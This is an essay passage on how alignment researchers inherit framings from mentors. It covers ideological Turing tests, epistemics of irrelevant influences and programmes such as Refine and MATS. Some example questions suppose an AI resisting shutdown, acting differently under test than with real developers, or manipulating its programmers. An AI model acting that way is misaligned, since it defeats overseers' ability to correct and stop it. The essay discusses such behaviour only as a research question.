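Suppose a mentee who trained on the shutdown button problem reads Marks and colleagues' account of AI characters and finds it vague. The mentee tries to improve it by writing, "Training text gives the AI a utility function that puts a high value on acting like a helpful assistant." This version is clearer, at least to someone who thinks in payoffs, and it lets the mentee ask what such an AI would gain by manipulating its programmers.

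But the character view doesn't include a utility function, and it allows an AI's reaction to shutdown to change with the character a conversation brings out. In the improved version, the AI has the same goal in every conversation. If the AI accepts shutdown in one conversation and resists it in another, the mentee will look for a difference in what the AI believed about the two situations, and probably won't think to look in the training text.

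In the other direction, someone who studies AI characters might restate the utility view as a worry that models learn to act like the ruthless machines in science fiction, which would make better stories the obvious remedy. But the utility view's argument about shutdown doesn't depend on which stories the AI has read.

Both steelmen are respectable views, but both leave out the disagreement. A forum comment, *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing Test*, explains that this happens because people who steelman a view keep only the parts they can translate into what they already consider good. The philosophy paper *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014) uses the term "iron man" for wrongly strengthening an opponent's argument. A mentee can check for this by asking which project would follow from the steelman. If nobody in the rival lineage would want to start it, the steelman probably belongs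 to the mentee's own framing.

Zack M. Davis defends steelmanning in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a 2024 reply to Bensinger. There is a good case for the view in his title, because someone who wants to know whether an AI will resist shutdown needs the best arguments on the question, including any that nobody has made yet. But a mentee who wants to understand a rival lineage should be able to state its view before improving it. Yudkowsky, whom Bensinger also quotes, allows people to offer a steelman openly, as the nearby view that seems most plausible on their own assumptions. The other person can then say what is missing.

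### Whether outsiders can learn a community's language

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans were running similar tests before Caplan named his. They wanted to know whether someone can learn to talk like a specialist without being able to do the specialist's work, an ability they call interactional expertise. In their Imitation Game, a judge asks a full expert and someone who has only learned the language open-ended questions, and tries to tell which is which.

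In their best-known experiment, Collins says, judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colours normally (quoted in Mind Hacks, *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, 2008). He attributes this to colour-blind people having spent their lives among people who talk about colours. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports that judges could pick out people with less thorough exposure to a group's language.

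Collins also took the test. For more than 30 years he had studied physicists who work on gravitational waves, though he wasn't a physicist. An expert set seven questions, and nine researchers in the field compared Collins's answers with those of a gravitational physicist. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that seven couldn't tell which was the real physicist and two chose Collins.

This suggests that outsiders can understand a rival lineage, but Collins had prepared for 30 years. He also had to talk like an expert without having to build a detector. Much of the work in alignment theory is talking and writing, so it is less clear what an imitator there would lack. Kuhn's account of exemplars suggests that they might lack the ability to see what a new problem has in common with an old one.

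The colour-blindness result may be less relevant to alignment theory. A reviewer in American Scientist objected that Collins and Evans confuse expertise with ordinary abilities, and even count normal colour vision as a kind of expertise. Colour-blind people learn to talk about red and green from childhood, which may have little in common with picking up singular learning theory in a month.

### A protocol for a cohort

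A training programme could run a written version of the test in an afternoon, after some preparation:

1. **Questions.** A member of the rival lineage writes six questions. Two ask what its main terms mean, two ask which work is worth doing, and two present a new case.
2. **Answers.** The mentee and a real member with similar experience each answer in about 150 words per question, without notes or a language model.
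3. **Blinding.** An organiser removes names and formatting and puts the two sets of answers side by side in random order.
4. **Judging.** Ten other members of the rival lineage each choose the set they think is the imitation. They have to choose, even if they are unsure, and they write down what decided it.
5. **Scoring.** The organiser counts the correct choices and compares them with a threshold set beforehand.
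6. **Debrief.** The judges explain their reasons to the mentee, who rewrites the weakest answer.

Matching the real member's experience to the mentee's follows Caplan's advice to compare like with like. If a first-year mentee competes with the founder of an agenda, judges may detect only who has been in the field longer.

Blinding matters because judges who know who is pretending will look for mistakes. A libertarian who took up Caplan's challenge wrote liberal arguments for readers who knew his politics, and most thought he had failed. He blamed this partly on the readers being on guard (*Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011). Alignment lineages are also small enough for judges to recognise a colleague's prose, so the real answers should come from someone whose writing the judges don't know.

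The new cases are the best protection against memorised phrases. For the character framing, one question might be, "A model accepts shutdown in every test but keeps working when a real developer tells it to stop. What would you look at first?" A mentee from the utility lineage might start with what the model stands to gain by continuing. A real member might ask how the test and real conversations differ and which character each would bring out. If several judges mention this difference in the debrief, the mentee learns more than they could from the score alone. *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (2015) likewise treats qualitative analysis as part of the Imitation Game from the outset.

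### What ten judges can show

If the judges are only guessing, each has a one in two chance of being right. Ten guesses can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Exactly eight judges are right in 45 of these, exactly nine in 10, and all ten in 1. The chance that eight or more are right is therefore 56/1,024, or 0.055, and the chance that nine or more are right is 11/1,024, or 0.011. To stay below the usual 5% limit, a programme has to require at least nine correct judgements.

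The table compares guessing with judges who can partly detect the imitation:

| Chance that each judge is right | Eight or more of ten are right | Nine or more of ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 15% |
| 90% | 93% | 74% |

Ten judges will usually expose an imitation that nine in ten members would recognise. If only seven in ten would recognise it, the mentee escapes detection 85% of the time under the stricter threshold. A score of six or seven therefore doesn't show that the imitation is good, even though ten judges can show that one is poor.

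If the threshold is 26 correct judgments out of 40, judges who guess would reach it about 4% of the time, and judges who are right 70% of the time would reach it about 81% of the time. Few lineages can supply 40 judges for one mentee. Ten judges could each assess four mentees, but the result would then describe the group rather than any one mentee. The judgments also wouldn't be fully independent, because a judge who notices a giveaway may find it in all four imitations.

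Testing many mentees separately makes a false alarm more likely. If ten mentees all wrote perfect imitations, the chance that at least one would be "exposed" is about 43% with a threshold of eight and 10% with a threshold of nine. This is another reason to use the scores for feedback rather than to decide who gets a place in the next programme.

### How well people imitate their opponents

Political experiments suggest that short imitations are easy. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study in which 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were a Democrat or a Republican, half of them pretending. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes for money and did no better than chance, even when the writer claimed to belong to their own party. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as moderates.

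Readers in this study also called too many statements real, which is a reason to make judges choose between two answers instead of assessing one at a time. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy overall, so a programme shouldn't give extra weight to judges who feel sure. Writers couldn't predict which of their own statements would succeed, so a mentee's feeling of having understood a rival is probably poor evidence of understanding.

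But 100 convincing words may not show understanding, because anyone who follows the news knows what each party says about abortion and immigration. A statistical model identified the fakes about 70% of the time, so the imitations differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed. One commenter pointed out that Turing's judges could ask questions. A pretender who has to explain why they believe something and answer a particular objection is less likely to pass by repeating slogans, so a programme could add ten minutes of anonymous written questions.

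Brand and colleagues measured how much people agreed with imitated reasons instead of whether they could detect them. They asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of a dispute about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons without knowing who had written them. On a seven-point scale, people agreed with imitated reasons for their own side between 0.03 and 0.75 points less, on average, than with genuine ones. Between 54% and 71% of the imitations passed, meaning the view's real holders agreed with them at least as much as with a typical genuine reason.

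Two details make this less impressive. First, Brand and colleagues put all the reasons into the first person and removed insults, so a writer who sneered at the other side could still pass. Second, the pass mark for vegans' imitations was low. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about genuine reasons for not being vegan, rating them 4.49 on average, and Brand and colleagues rounded this to 4 to set the pass mark. An imitation could therefore pass when non-vegans neither agreed nor disagreed with it. By this measure 71% passed, but only 32% did when Brand and colleagues required clear agreement.

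They had expected people who read more about the topic, or discussed it more with opponents, to do better. Neither group did, and among vegans and non-vegans, both groups did worse by the stricter measure. Participants estimated their own reading and discussion, and much of the reading may have come from their own side. Still, the result is a warning to mentees who assume they understand a rival's work because they have read it.

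According to Experimental History, however, Mike Yeomans found that people were bad at imitating supporters and opponents of Obamacare, the 2010 American health insurance law.

None of these political experiments tested researchers, and none of the experiments here tested views about alignment. Collins's test had researchers as judges, but it was about physics. GreaterWrong's list of forum posts, *Ideological Turing Tests*, includes the results of a 2015 test on vegetarianism. The closest case in AI is the video calls in Rosenberg and colleagues' study, but the listeners knew who was summarising their views, and nobody had to pass as a member of the other group. Alignment framings are probably harder to imitate than party loyalties, because few people hear them explained every day.

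### Whether imitation changes the imitator's mind

Understanding a view is different from taking it seriously, and an exercise can produce one without the other. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a simple way to reduce bias by giving supporters and opponents of the death penalty studies on whether it deters murder. People in such experiments usually find fault with the study that contradicts them and come away more convinced of their own view. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased didn't help, but it helped to ask them to consider whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

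Imagining oneself as an opponent may work less well. In 2019, Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker asked people to write arguments against their own position. Those who first took the perspective of someone on the other side became less open to that side than those who only wrote the arguments. The researchers suggest this happened because people who imagined an opponent based their arguments on the opponent's values, which they didn't share. The effect was weaker when the imagined opponent had values like their own.

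Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, found a more hopeful result among 203 students. They randomly assigned them to argue for or against their own position on policies such as abortion regulation, and rewarded those whom judges found both persuasive and authentic. Students who wrote for the opposite side moved towards it by 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for those who wrote for their own. In live debates the shifts were 0.61 and 0.19, though the abstract gives 0.51 instead of 0.61. Two to six weeks later, students who had argued for the opposite side were still closer to it than at the start, by 0.73 standard deviations after writing and 0.50 after debating.

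Students whom the judges found authentic did not move further than the others. If that holds more widely, the benefit comes from preparing the case, and a mentee who fails the test may gain as much as one who passes. The writing figures come from only 52 students, and Gamba and colleagues did not randomly assign students to write or debate, so the difference between the two formats is weak evidence about which works better.

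These results don't contradict Catapano's, because the comparisons differ. Gamba and colleagues compared arguing for the other side with arguing for one's own. Catapano and colleagues compared two ways of arguing for the other side, and found that people persuaded themselves more when they didn't first imagine being an opponent. A steelman built from one's own values is a poor guide to what rivals think, but it may loosen one's own view more than imagining being a rival does, which is a use Bensinger's argument leaves out. Nobody in these experiments was steelmanning in quite this sense, so the idea needs a direct test.

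Caplan also concluded that a position is less likely to be correct if people who understand it still reject it. This is reasonable when only one side understands the other. If utility theorists and character researchers can each pass as the other and still disagree, the two pieces of evidence roughly cancel. The mentee then knows that misunderstanding isn't the main problem, but still has to decide who is right.

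A mentee working alone can easily use the question from 1984 for that decision. In the ShutdownMod trials, models rarely ignored a request to stop. A mentee from the utility lineage might dismiss this result on the grounds that today's models are too weak to be evidence about superintelligence. The mentee can then ask whether they would have dismissed the trials if the models had ignored 80% of the requests.

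## Deciding which inherited framings to keep

A mentee needs much less evidence to work within a framing than to believe it. Deciding whether to believe it is harder, partly because a different mentor would probably have taught the mentee to believe something else.

### Cohen's worry

The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed this problem in his own case, which *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) examines at length. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean ("bachelors are unmarried") from those true because of how the world is ("some bachelors live in Leeds"). He later realised that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while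 those at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

For a mentee, the argument would go like this:

1. I hold this framing because of the mentor I had.
2. Having had that mentor doesn't make the framing true.
3. Another mentor would have led me to a rival framing, and I would have been just as sure of it.
4. Before I started, I had no reason to think that my mentor was the one more likely to be right.
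5. So I should be less sure of the framing than I am.

One objection is that every belief has causes of this kind. A reviewer of Cohen's book in New Left Review added that few people would call their own beliefs irrational just because an opposing case they haven't heard might be equally strong. But Cohen had heard the opposing case, and so has a mentee who has read work from a rival lineage.

Some causes of a belief also justify it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen. A mentor's opinion can also justify the belief it causes if there is evidence that the mentor judges such questions well. White argues that causes that don't justify a belief are troubling only when they point to something else, such as a disagreement among able people. On his view, mentees who already knew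 that another lineage disagreed with them learn little more by discovering how they came to hold their own position. White also warns that if we had to vindicate our reasoning on independent grounds before trusting it, we would have to doubt almost everything.

Vavova answers with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, and become convinced that they do. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw hidden images that made them misread the data. You can't reasonably reply, "Pets do help, and I believe they do, so I must have been in the other half." The experimenters could have seen such images too, but they have no evidence of this, so they needn't worry.

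She concludes that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good reason to think you are mistaken, where that reason doesn't depend on the belief or on your arguments for it. You don't have to prove that you are reliable, so her principle avoids White's general scepticism. It also applies where nobody disagrees, since if one dictator had brainwashed everyone, they would still have reason to worry.

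Cohen does have to revise under this principle. He considered the two schools equally good, and if there is a fact about the distinction, one school was leading its students into error. He can't assume it was Harvard. He could have if he had known, for example, that Harvard's leading critic of the distinction was charismatic and Oxford's leading defender was dull, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely to adopt a view because of the person teaching it.

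### When two framings are both reasonable

In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) defends people who keep their beliefs after such a discovery. Her argument depends on permissivism, the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational conclusion. For instance, palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs may all be reasoning well.

She asks why an irrelevant influence should ever worry us. Suppose you solve a logic problem and then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to put a reason-distorting drug in your coffee. You should become less confident, either because your answer may be irrational or because it may be false. For a logic problem, it makes no practical difference which explanation is right. But if two rival conclusions are both rational, your upbringing may have determined which one you reached without making you irrational.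 In that case, only the possibility that your conclusion is false gives you a reason to worry.

Schoenfield rejects the second explanation with the example of a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, weighs the arguments about God and comes to believe. He knows that the case is permissive, meaning that someone else could rationally conclude the opposite from the same evidence. If he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds to expect that he picked the true conclusion. The second explanation would therefore require him to give up his belief, although nothing irrelevant has influenced him. It would also require everyone else to give up their beliefs in permissive cases.

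Someone less committed to permissivism could accept that result and say that the man in the cave ought to be unsure too. Being unsure is safer for a mentee whose belief will affect how people build AI systems, because a reasonable mistake can do as much damage as an unreasonable one.

Even Schoenfield is less confident about Cohen's case than about religious beliefs from childhood. Early beliefs shape the rest of a person's thinking, so they probably fit with it. A belief acquired in graduate school may conflict with standards the student already had. Most mentees are in Cohen's position, since they arrive as adults already trained in another subject.

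Mentees can check whether a new belief conflicts with the standards of evidence they used to hold. Suppose a mentee from experimental machine learning used to reject untested claims about systems, but now accepts a claim about all capable agents because of a theorem about ideal ones. The mentee may have learned that theorems can establish more than they once thought. But if they can't say what persuaded them to relax the old standard, they have a reason to doubt the new belief, whether or not the theorem is correct.

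### What a mentee should conclude

Suppose two mentors accept the same applicant, who picks the one in London because a friend lives there. The London mentor teaches that advanced AI will maximize a fixed utility function, and the other teaches that it won't. Students of each leave 85% confident in what they learned. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so the students' confidence should average 50% and is 35 percentage points too high. Vavova gives no formula for how far to revise, but a mentee who has no independent reason to prefer the London mentor should end up near 50%.

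The mentee's confidence can rise again if new evidence supports the claim, such as a successful prediction or an argument that students of the other mentor also accept. An independent reason to trust one mentor more would also help, for example if one assigns the best critics' work and the other discourages students from reading it. But mentees should look for the guru effect in their own stream first, because people seldom regard admiration for their own teacher as a distortion.

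Vavova also considers someone whose beliefs all rest on one foundation. Her principle doesn't require this person to revise their beliefs, because if they set the foundation aside, they would have nothing left to assess it with. A framing can feel like such a foundation after years of training. But a mentee's knowledge of statistics, programming and other people doesn't depend on whether AI systems maximize utility, so they nearly always have something independent to assess the framing with.

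*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) describes gray cases, in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief causes justified unease but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Learning about the influence can still provide a practical reason to act. For a mentee, the obvious step is to go back over the arguments with someone from another lineage.

### Moving towards the average opinion

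If a mentor's influence makes mentees doubt their own judgment, they might rely on everyone's judgment instead. Richard Ngo's blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) starts with the simplest case, in which you disagree with someone who is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you are and has the same starting assumptions. You then have no reason to prefer your opinion just because it is yours.

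Gregory Lewis goes much further in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He argues that people should nearly always follow an idealized consensus of experts and give almost no weight to which view they find most persuasive.

The statistical case for averaging people's estimates is strong when their errors are independent. If each person's estimate is typically off by 10 points, the average of 25 independent estimates is typically off by only 2. But if the 25 people learned from the same mentor and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by 10 × √(0.5 + 0.5/25), or about 7.2 points, slightly worse than the average of two independent estimates. A mentee who wants to be modest about their own views should therefore consult someone from a different lineage before consulting a third colleague from their own.

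Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is the best-known case against modesty. He argues that experts' reliability depends on what their institutions reward, and that outsiders can sometimes see when institutions reward the wrong things. His main example is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. The bank's decision-makers had little to gain personally from getting this right. He sided with economists who criticised the policy, and by his account Japan's economy improved after the bank changed course. He also suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because of self-doubt and anxiety about status, though he says one should assess the idea before psychoanalysing its supporters.

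The example supports independent judgment less than it seems to, since Yudkowsky chose between groups of experts and didn't work out monetary policy alone. But it does show that somebody has to decide which experts count. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a reader cautioned that Yudkowsky was criticising more than this strong version of modesty. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, a short summary of the essay, raised another difficulty. If experts on knowledge think that some people shouldn't practise strong modesty, a modest person seems obliged to agree with them.

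In alignment theory, the choice of experts can determine the answer. The two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study ended with median estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI. Averaging the probabilities gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%. Both are standard ways to combine forecasts, and modesty gives no reason to prefer either one.

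Framings are even harder to average. Someone can believe that an AI has a 40% chance of acting like a utility maximizer, but can't write a proof about an agent that is 40% a maximizer. Modesty can help mentees decide how much to believe a framing's claims about real systems, but they still have to choose a framing to work in.

### Keeping two numbers

Lewis recommends distinguishing the probability that seems right "by my lights" from the one you hold "all things considered", after allowing for what others think. In his example, someone's own impression is 0.8 but their credence is 0.6. Sharing your own impression is usually more useful, because other people can combine it with theirs without counting anyone's opinion twice.

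A reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* proposed a model of what goes wrong otherwise. People take turns guessing a cow's weight, after hearing all earlier guesses. If each guess after the first is 80% the average of the earlier guesses and 20% the person's own observation, the first person's observation still makes up about 43% of the average after 100 guesses (the product of 1 − 0.2/*i* for *i* from 2 to 100). If nobody defers, it makes up 1%. The reader's simulations are unpublished, but anyone can check this product. The founder of a lineage could have a similar influence on its opinions for a long time, even if every later member also thinks about the question.

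A mentee could record both numbers each month for four or five claims, with a sentence explaining any change:

| Claim: an AI trained only on results will resist shutdown | By my lights | All things considered | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fellowship | 0.4 | 0.4 | – |
| Week 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | "Talked it through with my mentor" |
| Week 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Found that the argument assumes the AI has one long-term goal |

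The week 5 entry is the one to investigate, because the mentee's own impression doubled and the mentee gives a conversation as the reason, without mentioning an argument. By week 10 the mentee has identified a premise that someone else could check.

### Working on a framing without believing it

The mentee in the table might still spend the next year on shutdown. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as true) from pursuing it (working on it to see where it leads). He thought scientists should accept the approach that has solved the most important problems so far, but could reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster than its rivals. Galileo's physics at first explained much less than Aristotle's, but it was making rapid progress on the problems it addressed.

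Laudan's test is harder to apply to alignment theory, where a lineage largely decides for itself what counts as a solved problem. A lineage that keeps inventing and solving its own puzzles would seem to be making rapid progress. To guard against this, a mentee could count only results that someone in another lineage would consider progress. One such result from the off-switch game might be that private information can make a helpful assistant act without asking, because anyone who builds assistants could use that finding.

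Philip Kitcher gave a second reason to pursue a theory one doubts, in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). He showed that a community can do better by dividing its members between approaches, even when everyone agrees which approach is more promising. Suppose ten researchers can work on approach A or approach B, with these invented chances of success:

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
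|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 7 | 3 | 66% | 25% | 74.5% |

The last three researchers add only 4 percentage points to A's chances, so they are more useful on B. This assumes that the two approaches succeed or fail independently. If B could work only when A does, moving anyone to B would be a waste.

Kitcher also argued that ambition can produce a sensible division of labour. If approach A has a 70% chance of success and its ten researchers are equally likely to get the credit, each has a 7% chance of getting it. A researcher who would have a 10% chance working alone on approach B does better by switching, even if they don't care about the community. Alignment fellows have weaker incentives of this kind, because jobs and recommendations tend to come from lineages that already have many people. A mentee who can take the risk should therefore give some weight to how few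 others are working in a framing, and a funder should give this more weight than a mentee does.

### Whether lineages should keep to themselves

Division of labour works only if people don't all abandon an approach at the first bad result. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a model in which scientists choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. In each round, they use whichever they think is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Only those who use the new treatment produce information about it, so if it is better but everyone gives it up, nobody will ever find out.

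Suppose the new treatment works 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. In about 46% of trials with 1,000 patients, the new treatment will succeed with fewer than half the patients by chance. If everyone sees the same few unlucky trials, they may all drop the treatment together. If each scientist hears from only two neighbours, somebody is likely to keep using it long enough for the chance variation to average out. In Zollman's simulations, these sparsely connected communities chose the better treatment more often, though they took longer.

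His historical example is stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

"In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?" (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tests the model under many more conditions. It finds that less communication helps only in a narrow range of cases, where the treatments are nearly equal, each trial is small and there are few scientists. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, for example, fewer than one in 1,000 trials of 1,000 patients each will make it look worse than the old one. Misleading results are then so rare that scientists need little protection from them, and communication speeds up learning.

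Zollman's result is poor support for a lineage that wants to ignore its critics, even though alignment theory has few researchers and ambiguous evidence and so may seem to fall within that narrow range. In the model, anyone who keeps working on the better approach gets results that favour it on average. But proving theorems about utility maximizers doesn't by itself give a theorist evidence about whether future AI will be one.

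Zollman also found that scientists with extreme initial beliefs can preserve an approach through a run of bad luck, much as Kuhn thought dogmatic training could. But when he combined extreme beliefs with limited communication, the community never agreed on the better option. An alignment lineage whose members train students narrowly and seldom read their rivals' work has both conditions. Mentees can avoid this by reading everybody's results while working stubbornly on one approach.

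### Four decisions

A mentee can make one of four decisions about each inherited framing. Each decision should have a review date in the calendar, though the specific dates below are only suggestions.

| Decision | Grounds | Sign that it was wrong | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as a belief | Evidence that people in other lineages accept supports what the framing implies about real systems | One of its predictions fails, or the evidence turns out to persuade only people who already agreed | After a year, or when a relevant test reports |
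| Keep as a working assumption | It is producing results that outsiders can use, or it is promising and few people are pursuing it | All recent work has gone into repairing the framing, or the mentee has begun to cite it as a fact | At the end of each project, and within six months |
| Suspend | Rival framings fit the evidence about equally well, and nothing the mentee is doing depends on the answer | A decision comes up that does depend on it, or the mentee's drafts still assume it | When the next relevant evidence is due, and within a year |
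| Drop | Its claims about real systems have failed, or only the mentor's opinion supports them, and another framing can do the same work | The mentee can no longer solve a problem that the framing made easy, or a rival lineage starts using it successfully | Once, after a year |

A mentee extending the off-switch game might use all four options. They could keep the belief that some AI agents can change the machinery they run on, because coding agents already edit their own instructions. They could treat expected-utility maximization as a working assumption, because the proofs need it, and say so in the paper's first paragraph. They could suspend the assumption that one AI will outpace all others, because the theorem doesn't depend on it. They could drop the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows, because real users don't and the result changes without that assumption.

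The mentee should give a dated copy of these decisions to a friend in another lineage, because by the review date the mentee may sincerely but falsely remember having had doubts all along.

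## What mentors and training programmes can do

Mentees can review their framings only after inheriting them, but mentors and training programmes can act earlier because they decide whom newcomers learn from and what they read first. One programme tried to stop newcomers from inheriting framings at all.

### Refine: training without specialist mentors

In 2022 Adam Shimi argued that alignment had too few distinct approaches, partly because of how researchers were trained. He wrote that nearly every route into conceptual research involved learning from someone already doing it. Newcomers adopted their mentor's "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of, and then found it hard to explore a very different approach. Shimi also blamed inflated entry requirements, such as knowing all the earlier literature, and the lack of feedback for people working alone.

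His remedy was Refine, a three-month incubator that he ran at the AI company Conjecture from August to October 2022. He was its only mentor, a generalist who tried to see the value and the faults in almost any approach. The plan was for the five participants to spend two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers can know things, then ten weeks trying out ideas. A participant would propose an idea and discuss with Shimi what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw a way to improve the idea, the participant would keep working on it; otherwise, they would write up the attempt and start in a new direction.

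Shimi wanted Refine to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training first.

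He gave three explanations. First, he had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. Second, he had not selected hard enough for people who want to start at once, can handle the stress of independent research, generate their own ideas and learn from mistakes. Third, the sessions had consisted mostly of feedback on ideas and discussion of two topics, "Unbounded Atomic Optimization" and "Epistemological Vigilance". He now thought participants should begin by doing structured exercises, looking for flaws in existing models of alignment, and quickly surveying current research.

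The last explanation shows how hard it is to avoid passing on a framing. Both topics were Shimi's own, so the generalist had a framing to pass on too. His improved programme would also start by teaching newcomers how existing researchers see the problem, which he thought was the source of the commitments. Several established researchers, including John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, had agreed to evaluate the participants' work, which gave anyone hoping for funding a reason to keep their work understandable to researchers in existing lineages.

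Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work. If each had a one in five chance of producing a new agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in five attempts is consistent with a success rate as high as about 45%. Shimi also judged the result only a few weeks after the programme ended, and had no comparison group of mentees with ordinary mentors.

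Participants did benefit in other ways. They published about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum and met many researchers, and all of them said they would highly recommend the programme. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants had finished with a deep understanding of the problem. But some of the five participants had already been working in alignment, and Shimi also received negative feedback.

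Shimi planned no second cohort, partly because he had begun to doubt the programme's goal. Training new researchers leaves them to work out what would solve alignment, and he had his own plan for tackling that question. His doubt applies to any programme that judges its success by the number of new agendas it produces, since variety helps only if some of those agendas are good.

### "Download but don't defer"

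In a 2023 post, MATS responded to the worry that its scholars (now called fellows) would adopt their mentors' assumptions without examining them. MATS kept its specialist mentors but tried to limit deference in other ways. It told scholars to "download but don't defer", which means learning the mentor's model without treating it as their own conclusion. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar submitted a research plan that named a threat model, explained how the project would address it and set deadlines. Scholars usually shared an office with their own stream, but MATS tried to mix the streams in housing and discussion groups, and its seminars included opposing views. Several scholars switched mentors when their interests diverged. Separate support staff helped with problems that scholars wouldn't take to the person evaluating them.

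One commenter thought that too little deference was the greater danger. MATS had also worried about newcomers filling the field with naive views, and the commenter suggested that this happens partly because newcomers learn from each other when they should learn from experienced researchers. If the field is making progress, it will have more and more people worth deferring to, at least at first.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that the field fills with naive, overconfident opinions if nobody absorbs the experts' models, so MATS selects scholars who can absorb them. But he said that if everybody absorbs the models and defers to the experts, the result is "paradigm-locked, non-critical takes", so MATS also encourages scholars to examine assumptions and argue with their peers.

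The remedy for the first failure is probably stronger than the remedy for the second, because every scholar goes through selection, while debate competes with research for their time. In its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS held seven weekly discussions of disputed questions, such as how general AI will arise and how hard alignment is. Scholars could opt out. The median scholar attended four, and about 57% wanted fewer, so MATS planned to make later discussions opt-in. Opt-in discussions save time, but the scholars who are surest of their mentor's answers have the least reason to sign up.

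That winter MATS also switched from using support staff who rarely spoke to mentors to using research managers who kept mentors informed about their scholars' progress. One mentor found the reports extremely useful. But a scholar who doubts the mentor's framing also needs to be able to talk to someone who doesn't report to the mentor.

The research plan is a weak check on deference too, because a scholar can copy the mentor's threat model. MATS could ask scholars to add a sentence naming a threat model under which their project would be useless. Someone extending the off-switch game might name Critch's automated economy, where off switches don't help.

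### Theory programmes in 2025 and 2026

Current theory programmes differ in whom they recruit, when fellows meet rival approaches and who chooses the project.

The PIBBSS fellowship comes closest to fixing Refine's recruitment problem. It looks for researchers in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy. About 20 fellows will work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Applicants don't need a project, since they develop one and find a mentor during the interviews. Shimi noted in 2022 that even PIBBSS had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, like the social sciences.

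Outsiders can also end up working inside an established framing. Kosoy, a mentor for the summer 2026 fellowship, asked fellows to choose from a list of projects in her learning-theoretic agenda. Typically, a fellow would explain one of the agenda's existing ideas more rigorously. A mathematician may bring new techniques to such a project but will have little chance to pose the problem differently.

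Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, offers a broad taught course as well as mentorship. Iliad's *Announcing* describes how it turned an earlier research residency into a month-long course, the Intensive, and a three-month mentored fellowship. Students who do well on the course can go on to the fellowship. According to Iliad, 16 of 40 applicants took the April 2026 course, which had 20 modules, one per day. Singular learning theory, natural abstractions and debate each had a day, and the day on interpretability ended with a discussion of major critiques of the field. A day is enough to learn that a rival lineage exists and to try a few of its exercises, but probably not to see problems as its members do.

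Even a broad course can present a framing as a fact. Iliad's materials, for example, included the coherence argument that Elliott Thornley disputes. Someone who had written a critique of the argument was surprised that the materials didn't cite it. Someone else replied that the critique was correct and important, but that people find the argument convincing because its axioms fit many real tasks, such as making a profit. Another module distinguished representing preferences with a utility function from stronger claims about coherence, so the omission may have been an oversight among the course's roughly 20 contributors. An outsider could point it out only because Iliad had published the materials. The Dovetail fellowship, another programme, had also added them to its reading list, so mistakes in them could spread further.

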